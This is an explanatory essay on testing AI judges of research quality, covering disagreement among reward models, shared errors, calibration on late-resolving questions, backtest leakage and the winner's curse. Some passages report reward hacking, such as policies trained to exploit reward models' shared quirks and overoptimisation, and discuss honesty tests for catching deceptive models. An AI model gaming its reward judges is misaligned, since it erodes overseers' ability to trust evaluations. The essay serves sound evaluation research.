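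Judges are less likely to pick the same summary out of 16 than out of two, so low agreement alone doesn't show that accuracy fell. The pretraining seed provides better evidence, because changing it barely affected accuracy on familiar data but changed agreement by almost 17 points. Disagreement also grew when the researchers trained a language model to earn high rewards, which made its summaries less like those the reward models had learned from. The largest of these reward models had only three billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

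For *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them score the same answers from 1 to 20. The median variance of the ten scores ranged from 3.81 on ordinary chat to 5.14 on safety questions, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The models may again have been small, since their 2025 paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, describes an ensemble of ten built on Gemma-2B-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

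Much of this variation arose because some judges gave higher scores overall than others. A judge that adds two points to every score still ranks proposals in the same order. Banerjee and colleagues removed these offsets by subtracting each model's score for the worse answer from its score for the better one. The mean variance fell from 4.22 to 2.37 on ordinary chat, and from 4.71 to 0.09 on reasoning questions.

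On a set of harder chat questions, the variance fell to 0.80, so the models seemed to disagree less than on ordinary chat. This is the opposite of what the warning sign predicts, but variance may be misleading here. If the two answers to a hard question are close in quality, the score differences will be small. Ten judges whose differences range from −0.5 to 0.5 have a low variance, yet are split over which answer is better. A team should therefore count split decisions as well as measure the variance.

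Ready-made judges can differ even more. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models from five developers rate 898 papers submitted to the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rated the ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. The two models' average ratings therefore differed by 2.35 points.

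The direction of the bias depended largely on the model family. The Llama and Qwen models tended to be generous, while GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were stricter. The size of the bias also varied between research areas, so subtracting a fixed amount from each model's scores wouldn't remove it. These models were not trained as research-quality judges, and the comparison doesn't test whether they disagree more on open questions.

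The 12 models also shared some tendencies. Most rated papers higher than people did, and nearly all devoted a smaller share of their criticism to a lack of clarity. If people were right about the clarity of those papers, comparing the models with one another would not have revealed the problem.

### Errors that judges share

A simple model shows what a comparison between judges can't detect. Suppose that the score from judge j is

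score = true quality + c + uⱼ

where c is an error that every judge makes on that proposal, and uⱼ is judge j's own error. Both kinds of error average zero and are independent of each other. The shared error has variance s, and each judge's own error has variance v. Subtracting one judge's score from another's removes both the true quality and the shared error, which leaves

expected squared gap = E[(u₁ − u₂)²] = 2v

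The expected squared error is s + v for a single judge and s + v/10 for the average of ten judges. The table uses invented values.

| | Shared variance s | Own variance v | Squared gap between two judges | Squared error of one judge | Squared error of ten judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable questions | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Open questions, more shared error | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.94 |
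| Open questions, more separate error | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.22 |

When only the shared error grows, each judge's squared error rises from 0.5 to 1.3, but the gap between judges stays at 0.8, so the team would see no warning sign. If only the separate errors grow, each judge becomes just as inaccurate, but the gap triples. Separate error is also easier to fix, because averaging ten judges cancels most of it but leaves the shared error.

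*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can separate true quality from an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give the honesty test an 8. Its true quality might be 8, with no shared error, or 4, with a shared error of 4 points. Both cases produce the same scores, so the team needs either an outside measure of quality or a further assumption to tell them apart.

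### How much error real judges share

The evidence suggests that language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The models did this substantially more often if both were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber et al., 2025) also documents correlated failures across model families. Like the first paper's measure, its similarity measure corrects for accuracy, but it also includes correct answers and the models' probabilities.

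If better models make more similar mistakes, disagreement becomes less useful as judges improve. A panel of newer judges might disagree less than the panel it replaced because its members are right more often, because they share more errors, or both. The team can't assume that disagreement will reveal the same share of errors as before.

Kim and colleagues' measure needs questions with several wrong answers. Two judges choosing between two proposals always agree when both are wrong, so the measure would always be 100 percent. On checkable pairs, a team can instead compare how often both judges are wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. If each judge is wrong on 20 percent of pairs, both would be wrong on 4 percent by chance. If they are both wrong on the same 12 percent, their errors overlap heavily, perhaps because some pairs are hard for everyone.

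Gong and colleagues' management judges show a similar overlap. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Each pair of management judges had a kappa between 0.50 and 0.60. With four tiers used equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, so these values mean two judges chose the same tier for roughly 63 to 70 percent of the pitches.

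The judges were right on about 57.5 percent of the pitches on average, which doesn't explain that much agreement. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong tiers, two judges would have agreed on about 39 percent of the pitches, for a kappa of about 0.19. The judges must often have succeeded and failed on the same pitches. Some of this overlap would arise anyway if a few pitches were much easier than others and wrong answers tended to fall in a neighbouring tier.

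Gong and colleagues regard the similarity between different models as evidence that the models found a real signal in the data. They may be right, since the judges were far more accurate than chance, but judges trained on the same journal record would also resemble one another if they had all learned its biases. Averaging two judges helped little. It raised accuracy in management from 59.2 to 60.8 percent, but in five of the other seven fields accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Gong and colleagues attribute those results mainly to one judge being better than its partner.

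Kappa was only 0.03 to 0.05 for the people who rated the same management pitches. This exaggerates the contrast with the models, partly because the human kappa was calculated for whole groups of raters rather than for pairs. The experts also roughly agreed on which pitches were better, even though they drew the lines between tiers in different places. They scored 0.307 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

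On familiar questions, agreement among judges is some evidence that they are right. All four management judges agreed on 14 pitches in the exceptional tier, and they were right about all 14. The sample is small, and the pitches came from the field the judges had trained on.

Afrin and Shihab express the overlap as an effective number of judges. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

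J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, panels of four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.8.

The true overlap may be smaller, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge. Any mistake by this reference judge looks like an opposite mistake by the whole panel. Their calculations show that random errors in a reference make the shared error look larger without changing how much the panel's members disagree.

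Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even among reward models from different pretraining runs. When they trained a chat model to earn high rewards, about half of its answers became lists under three of the five reward models and under the average of all five. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that separately trained models vary most on borderline cases, and that far from their training data they can all make the same mistake. If so, disagreement might rise at first as questions become less familiar, then level off while errors keep growing.

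### When disagreement is a false alarm

Judges can also disagree when nothing is wrong with them. If one judge puts the chance that proposal A is better at 51 percent and another puts it at 49 percent, they have almost the same view but choose different winners. The evidence on open questions is often this evenly balanced, and experts disagree about these questions too. For example, a panel of judges that agreed on 77 percent of the pairs in Baig and colleagues' benchmark would be no more divided than the safety researchers were.

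Some disagreement between judges is random, because a language model may score the same proposal differently on a second reading. A team can measure this variation by having each judge score every proposal twice. If the squared gap averages 0.5 between two scores from the same judge and 0.8 between scores from two different judges, only the extra 0.3 reflects a lasting difference between the judges. The team should check whether that part grows on open questions.

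### Setting a baseline

A team can interpret a 30 percent disagreement rate on open questions only if it knows what rate to expect on equally difficult questions with known answers. It can sort checkable questions by difficulty, measure disagreement and error at each level, and compare each open question with checkable ones of similar difficulty. Baek and colleagues' method is a partial precedent, but it compares familiar images with unfamiliar ones rather than easy questions with hard ones.

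The measure of difficulty has to work for questions without known answers, so the team can't sort questions by how often the judges get them wrong. It could sort them by how strongly experts disagree, provided the experts judged the checkable questions before anyone knew the results. The table shows invented rates, in percent, for pairs of proposals.

| Share of experts in the minority | Judges disagree, checkable | Judges wrong, checkable | Judges disagree, open |
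|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 percent | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 to 30 percent | 18 | 20 | 31 |
| Over 30 percent | 30 | 37 | 32 |

Among pairs where 10 to 30 percent of experts disagree with the majority, the judges disagree with each other on 31 percent of the open pairs and 18 percent of the checkable ones. The experts were about equally divided over both kinds, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain the difference. With 100 pairs of each kind, the difference would be barely statistically significant.

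On the most contentious questions, the judges disagree on 32 percent of open pairs, close to the 30 percent on comparable checkable pairs. A team that compared the 32 percent with the average over all checkable questions would have raised a false alarm.

The baseline also shows whether disagreement rises as fast as error. In this example, disagreement is one point below the error rate on the easiest questions and seven points below on the hardest, which is the kind of failure Kirsch and Gal warn about. If the gap widens steadily as checkable questions get harder, it may be wider still on open ones. The team should then treat disagreement on open questions as a low estimate of error, even where it matches the baseline.

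### What makes judges independent

Disagreement among judges can't reveal errors that they all make, so it matters what the judges have in common. Judges that differ only in their final training seed share a base model, training examples and labels, and can all inherit the same faults from them. Using judges from different pretraining runs helps somewhat. When Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs to choose among 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90.0 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 percent for five models from the same run and 85.3 percent for a single model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest going further and using models from different developers.

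A fault in the labels, such as counting ignorance as dishonesty, can affect every judge trained on them, even if different teams built the judges. Experimental results, journal tiers and researchers' preferences probably have different faults as labels, so a team could train a separate judge on each.

Such a varied panel creates a new source of false alarms, because its judges predict different things. A method may work well but be too minor for a leading journal, so the judge trained on results and the one trained on journals should disagree about it. Jiang and colleagues' result doesn't apply to such a panel, because it concerns repeated runs of a single training procedure. The team therefore loses a numerical estimate of error, but has a better chance of noticing errors that similar judges would share.

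Varied judges can still share an error, so the team needs an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab show that two such measures can correct for each other's random errors if those errors are independent. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. This is hard to arrange on open-ended questions. When they used two separate judges from different model families as references, the rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

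Planted errors give the team a limited way to check the judges without relying on their agreement, because the team knows which version is worse. Suppose five judges score the honesty test before and after the team removes the step that checks what the model knows. If four judges lower their scores and one doesn't, the disagreement shows which judge missed the gap. If none lowers its score, the judges still agree, but the team knows they all missed it.

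## Calibration that worsens on questions whose answers arrive late

Comparing the judges on a panel won't expose a gap in an argument that all of them miss, so the team needs an outside check. For some open questions, an experiment later finishes or a replication fails, and the team can then see whether the judge's verdict was right, which nobody could do when the judge gave it.

A team can record how confident the judge is in each verdict and later check how often it was right. A well-calibrated judge is right on about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence. The warning sign is good calibration on questions that resolve within weeks but poor calibration on held-out questions whose answers arrive months or years after the verdict. Because these later questions stayed open for so long, they probably resemble today's open questions more than quickly finished experiments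 do.

One reason to expect worse calibration on questions whose answers arrive late is that they often depend on several things going right. If an honesty test measures honesty only when four assumptions hold, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding, the test works with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A judge that learned from single experiments might find each assumption plausible and still give the test a 90 percent chance of working.

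### Measuring calibration

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a judge picks the better of two proposals in 100 pairs. It states 70 percent confidence on 60 pairs and gets 42 of them right, which is exactly 70 percent. On the other 40 pairs it states 90 percent and gets 30 right, or 75 percent. Its calibration error is

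0.6 × |0.70 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.06

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A verdict with 90 percent confidence costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For the same 100 pairs, the score is

(42 × 0.09 + 18 × 0.49 + 30 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.21

A judge that said 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

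Miscalibration accounts for only 0.009 of the 0.21, which comes from squaring the gap in each bin (0.4 × 0.15²). The other 0.201 is the uncertainty left inside the bins, which would have remained even if the judge had correctly stated 75 percent instead of 90. A team that tracks only the Brier score could therefore overlook a serious change in calibration. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) splits the score in a similar way for models that forecast world events. The models' average forecasts were between 37 and 42 percent on a set of questions where the answer was yes for only 29.2 percent.

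A forecaster can have a low calibration error without knowing which outcomes are more likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10 percent each and the rest about 0.5 percent, and one of the five becomes pope. The second forecaster has a worse calibration error, about 0.01 against 0, but a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. Similarly, a judge that fell back on the average success rate for every question whose answer arrives late would look well calibrated even though it could no longer tell good proposals from bad ones, so a team needs both the calibration error and the Brier score.

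### Locking the verdicts

The team gives the judge a set of open questions and records, for each one, the verdict, the confidence, the date, the exact version of the judge, and a rule for what will count as an answer. It then locks the record, for example by leaving a copy with somebody outside the team. As answers arrive, a person who hasn't seen the verdicts or confidences applies the rule. The team then measures calibration separately for questions with short and long waits.

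Paleka and colleagues call this kind of test the gold standard for evaluating forecasters, but impractical when developers want quick results. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) checks models' predicted research ideas against later papers, and likewise concludes that the test would be stronger if the forecasts were frozen before those papers appeared.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) comes close to this design in mathematics. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, with probabilities from 50 to 99 percent. Models of the same family then worked on all of them until 1 September. The researchers later removed five entries. Three weren't clear true-or-false questions, and the other two were missing conditions in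 their written versions, so their answers were correct as written but didn't solve the intended problems.

So even in mathematics, one question in twenty lacked a usable grading rule, and proposals about honesty would probably lack one more often. The longest wait was only twenty days, and the 50 percent threshold excluded the famous problems. This is a good model for how to lock forecasts, but it can't show how calibration changes over years.

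### Why the first answers can mislead

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, each with 80 percent confidence. Sixty of the questions resolve early, and the judge is right on 85 percent of them. The other 40 resolve late, and it is right on 55 percent. The judge is therefore right on 51 early questions and 22 late ones, or 73 percent overall.

A team that checks only the early answers finds that the judge was right 85 percent of the time where it claimed 80, and concludes that it is slightly underconfident. Once all the answers are in, the judge is overconfident by 7 points, so raising its confidence after the early reading would have made the problem worse. The judge didn't change in the meantime, because it had given all 100 verdicts on the first day.

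A well-calibrated judge can also show this warning sign, because early answers can differ from late ones for reasons unrelated to the judge. Suppose each of 100 questions asks whether a method will beat a certain benchmark within two years, and the judge gives every one a 60 percent chance. Sixty of the methods succeed, at an even pace over the two years, and 40 don't, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. After one year the team has 30 answers, all of them successes because nobody can declare a failure until the deadline, and the judge looks far too cautious. Of the 70 answers that arrive in the second year, 30 are successes, or 43 percent, and the judge looks overconfident.

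The team can avoid this false alarm by setting a date to check the answer to each question, and grouping questions by that planned wait instead of the actual one. A success that arrives early then stays in the two-year group with the failures. The team has to ignore any answer that arrives early until the planned date.

### How many answers a team needs

A judge that claims 80 percent and is really right 65 percent of the time is badly overconfident, but a small sample may not show it. If the observed rate matches the true one, the gap in standard errors is

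(0.80 − 0.65) / √(0.65 × 0.35 / n)

With 30 items this is 1.7, which chance could produce fairly easily, but with 100 items it is 3.1, which is hard to explain by chance. Those 100 items are all at one level of confidence, so checking several levels takes several hundred.

The warning sign is a difference between two groups, which takes even more data to detect. If the judge is right on 80 percent of the quick items and 65 percent of the slow ones, with 100 of each, the difference is 2.4 standard errors. With 30 of each, it is only 1.3.

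All of this assumes that the items are independent, and research questions often aren't. Paleka and colleagues note that many forecasts about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. Similarly, ten proposals that all rely on the same interpretability method would succeed or fail together. If 100 slow items fall into ten such groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they carry as much information as about 27 independent items (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the gap shrinks from 3.1 standard errors to 1.6.

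Small groups also inflate the calibration error, because it counts gaps in both directions. A perfectly calibrated judge that states 80 percent on every item will be off by about 10 points on average in a group of ten items, and by about 3 points in a group of a hundred. Slow items are usually scarcer than quick ones, so their calibration error will tend to be higher even when the judge is equally well calibrated on both. A team should compare groups of equal size, for example by drawing random subsets of the quick items that match the slow group in size.

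### How well calibrated current judges are

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model that picks the better of two summaries. On English text, the model was right 72.3 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.145. Translating the summaries into French, Spanish or German lowered accuracy to 65.7 percent and raised the calibration error to 0.200. Translating only the source texts lowered accuracy slightly, to 70.3 percent, but improved calibration.

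LeVine and colleagues then randomly inserted, deleted or replaced more and more words in the summaries. With a few changes, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence dropped too, and the model ended up better calibrated than on ordinary text. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original labels may no longer have applied to such scrambled summaries. But the pattern makes sense, because a model that is right half the time is well calibrated if its confidence is 50 percent. If judges of research behave the same way, their calibration would be worst on questions somewhat beyond the training data and could look fine on the most unfamiliar ones.

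Mule and colleagues later measured calibration in judges trained to predict which research idea will score higher on a benchmark. Before fine-tuning, the judges had Brier scores of about 0.25 to 0.26, no better than answering 50 percent every time. Fine-tuning lowered the scores to between 0.16 and 0.21 on test questions like those they were trained on, but the raw probabilities were still overconfident.

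The table covers two judges that Gong and colleagues trained on journal tiers. It shows their calibration error in four of the eight fields, and their accuracy in percent when they answer all pitches or only those they are most confident about.

| Field | ECE, GPT-4.1-nano | ECE, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, all pitches | Most confident 25 percent | Most confident 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.045 | 0.065 | 81 | 98 | 100 |
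| Economics | 0.084 | 0.106 | 67 | 97 | 98 |
| Political science | 0.078 | 0.127 | 54 | 67 | 82 |
| Management | 0.096 | 0.358 | 58 | 77 | 97 |

*The accuracies are averages over three judges per field.*

Gong and colleagues trained three models in every field. GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest calibration error of the three, averaging 0.092 over the eight fields. Judges were right on 94.6 percent of the pitches in their most confident tenth. That is impressive for a task with four possible answers, although a tenth is only 20 pitches per judge in most fields and 12 in management. GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning was right 32.4 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.626. If it was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 95 percent. The human experts in management were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

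High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate management judge in its own field, but it had by far the worst calibration error of the three judges compared on calibration. With so few judges, this could be a coincidence.

Gong and colleagues suggest fast-tracking or rejecting the cases where the judge is most confident and sending the rest to human reviewers. Their figures support this in the fields they tested. But the correct answer for each article was the journal that published it, which was already settled when the judge read the pitch. On open questions, a team would act on the most confident verdicts without checking them, and the table can't show whether those verdicts would still be right nine times in ten.

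### Forecasts over longer periods

Most evidence on longer waits comes from language models that forecast public events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Both got better Brier scores as the event came closer. Some models beat the market at longer range, but the market incorporated news faster and was more accurate near the end. *LEAP* (2026) also reports that forecasting gets harder as the gap between evidence and answer grows. Its method combines separate likelihoods into a forecast, and its advantage over a simpler method grew with that gap. This suggests that some of the loss at long range comes from how a model turns evidence into a probability, which developers may be able to improve.

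Forecasts made further ahead are based on less information, so neither result is the warning sign. A forecaster who says 95 percent the day before and is right 95 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.0475. If the same forecaster says 60 percent a year before and is right 60 percent of the time, the score is 0.24, which is much worse even though the calibration is perfect both times. Brier scores also depend on how common each outcome is. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who always states the true base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is 50 percent and 0.0475 when b is 5 percent.

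*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures calibration over long periods in models that predict how a series of numbers continues. These models predict a stretch of values, add their predictions to the input, and predict the next stretch. All of them were overconfident in long forecasts made this way, but less so when they covered the same period in fewer, longer stretches. A plausible reason is that the models treat their earlier predictions as data. A judge that reasons through a proposal step by step, and treats each conclusion as settled before going on, might become overconfident for the same reason, but these experiments didn't test judges.

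### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closest to checking judgements of research against later results. The same project supplied Wen and colleagues' 33 unpublished pairs. Expert reviewers had already scored ideas about prompting language models, some from human researchers and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then had people carry out the ideas and asked reviewers to score the results.

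They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea within a preferred topic. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the machine. The researchers had three months to carry out the project and hand in a four-page paper and the code. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives average scores out of 10.

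| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for machine ideas and 0.63 for human ones. Machine ideas fell significantly further on all four measures, going from significantly ahead before anyone ran an experiment to behind afterwards. The study establishes that reviewers had overrated the machine ideas by more, but not that the human ideas were better, because the final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point.

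The early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas. The 95 percent interval for the machine ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, which is consistent with a modest positive correlation but not a strong one.

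Si and colleagues considered whether the researchers had damaged the machine ideas by changing them. Ideas of both kinds went through about three changes each, nearly all to datasets, models or other details. In six machine ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which reviewers criticised. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

A better explanation, judging from the reviews, is that before the experiments reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that success was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or lacked an obvious comparison, though much of what they criticised had already been in the proposals.

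The study's scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a calibration error. The two panels of reviewers also overlapped only partly. Some of the fall in the overall score may come from stricter standards for finished papers, since human ideas lost 0.63 points overall but barely changed on the other measures. The extra 1.35 points that machine ideas lost are harder to explain by stricter standards, and waiting time can't explain them because both groups had the same three months. Reviewers seem to have given the machine's proposals credit for promised results that the experiments didn't produce.

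Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found something similar on a small scale. They paired ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting it look up related papers didn't prevent this.

### Slow checks on human reviewers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared reviewers' quality scores for NeurIPS 2014 submissions with the papers' citations seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Selection may explain part of this difference, because accepted papers mostly had high scores, which left less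 variation to correlate with citations.

Even seven years may be too short. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers for long periods of neglect followed by a burst of citations. They found no sharp boundary between such papers and ordinary ones, and many of the extreme cases became important in a field other than their own. The highly novel articles that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied fit the same pattern, doing poorly in their first three years but well when measured over fourteen.

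An answer can still change after it arrives, which is a problem for the test. A team that uses citations or expert opinion as answers should therefore keep the record open and score it more than once. Experimental results are less likely to reverse, though a failed replication can reverse them.

### Leakage in tests on past research

Few teams can wait for late answers, so some will prefer to test the judge on finished research, giving it only what people knew at some past date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways later information gets into such tests anyway.

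The judge may remember the answer. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If the model was trained on commentary from 2022, it doesn't have to infer from the statement that inflation will rise. A model's official cutoff date offers limited protection. GPT-4o's developers put its cutoff at October 2023, and the model normally denied knowing about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, because people had been discussing the meeting since October. They suggest using the model's release date as the limit instead.

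Search tools also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no such meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The search engine uses more recent data to rank old pages.

A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. If a 2025 test of resolved questions includes one from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimate that a forecaster could use this kind of clue to answer at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and 10 percent in another. They propose keeping only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

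Memory of outcomes is the most serious of these problems for a warning sign based on waiting time, because it can produce the same pattern. Suppose a team asks a judge to pretend that it is January 2024, but the judge's training data run to the middle of 2025. Those data may include the outcomes of experiments that finished in 2024, but not of those that finished in 2026. The judge's accuracy will then be lower on the slower questions, even if its judgement is equally good on fast and slow ones.

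A team can test whether a judge is remembering results by giving it only the title and date of each study and asking for the result. A judge that still does well is probably remembering. But *Reading or Remembering?* cautions that comparing such answers with chance assumes that a model without the answer guesses at random, and a judge that knows most new methods fail can beat chance without remembering anything. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) splits 500 questions by date at each model's training cutoff and compares average confidence with average accuracy on each side. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that hiding later documents doesn't fully remove what a model has stored from training.

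### Separating the wait from the difficulty

Even if the team has avoided these problems and the judge really is less reliable on questions whose answers arrive late, the delay may not be the cause, because questions that take years to answer are often harder. Delay and difficulty call for different responses.

A long wait for the answer matters if the world changes after the judge gives its verdict. For example, an honesty test might work on today's models but fail on later ones that can detect it. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that language models did increasingly badly on text written further beyond their training period, and Gong and colleagues' judge, trained on older articles, rated too many recent pitches exceptional. Retraining on newer research helps with this decay, but does much less for a judge that can't follow hard arguments, which is the most serious failure when judging open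 questions.

To tell the two apart, a team can again sort questions by how much experts disagree, this time on the day it records the verdicts. The table shows invented results for verdicts given with 80 percent confidence.

| | Answer due within six months | Answer due after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Experts mostly agree | 81 percent right | 79 percent right |
| Experts divided | 66 percent right | 64 percent right |

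If experts mostly agree on 80 percent of the quick questions but only 25 percent of the slow ones, the judge is right on 78 percent of the quick questions and about 68 percent of the slow ones. Among questions with similar expert agreement, the wait lowers accuracy by only 2 points. The rest of the 10-point fall comes from the larger share of hard questions among the slow ones.

The quick and slow questions also have to cover the same subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that language models' forecasting ability depends on what they are asked about, so comparing quick questions about benchmarks with slow ones about theory would confuse the effect of subject with that of waiting time. Alternatively, the team can put the same question to the judge two years, one year and one month before the answer is due. The judge then has more information each time, which should improve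 its Brier score, so the team should compare calibration instead.

### Questions that never resolve

Some questions drop out of the record. In Si and colleagues' study, 66 people started and 43 finished. Nearly all of the others left for personal reasons, but one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out. That idea has an early score but no later one, even though a good judge should have foreseen its failure.

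A judge can look well calibrated on the questions that have resolved and still be miscalibrated overall. Suppose it gives 100 verdicts with 80 percent confidence, 70 of the questions resolve, and it is right on 56 of those, which is exactly 80 percent. If it was wrong on all of the other 30, its true rate is 56 percent, and if it was right on all of them, 86 percent. Waiting longer narrows this range only if more of the questions resolve.

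Whether the honesty test measures honesty may be such a question. The team could instead ask something that will resolve, such as whether anyone will, within two years, catch a model that passed the test deceiving its users. If somebody does, the judge's score of 8 was probably too high. If nobody does, the model may be honest or may be deceiving users without getting caught, and the score would count as correct either way.

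## When a judge's errors begin to do damage

A wrong score for the honesty test does no harm until somebody acts on it. How soon that happens depends on how the team uses the judge.

A human reviewer can use the judge's score as advice and also read the proposal before deciding. The judge can also choose the best of many candidates, and the team may then read only the winner. Or its score can be the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write proposals that the judge scores highly.

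Suppose the judge gives an 8 to a proposed test that counts ignorance as dishonesty. A reviewer may notice the flaw, in which case the error wastes only some time. If the judge is choosing among 100 proposals, the error matters only if the flawed one ranks first, but overrating it makes that more likely. If the judge's scores are the reward in training, the model learns to write more proposals with the same flaw, and people may not read any of them until training ends.

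A judge's errors can do damage even when its scores are only advice. Ten reviewers who start from the same judge's score may all repeat its mistake. A reviewer with forty proposals and one free afternoon may read only the ten with the highest scores, so the judge has in effect rejected the other thirty.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the quality of the proposals is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5.

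Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When both means are 0, it becomes

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the ratio is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.8. The rest of its score is error in its favour. The table shows what happens if the judge is less accurate on open questions and the error variance rises to 4.

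| Error variance | Winning score, best of 100 | Winner's expected quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The winning score rises from 3.5 to 5.6 while the winner's quality falls from 1.8 to 1.1. A team that saw only the scores would think it had found a much better proposal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating the item's value.

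Selection still helps in this example, because a randomly chosen proposal has an expected quality of 0. But the less accurate judge would need about 16,000 proposals to find one as good as the better judge finds among 100.

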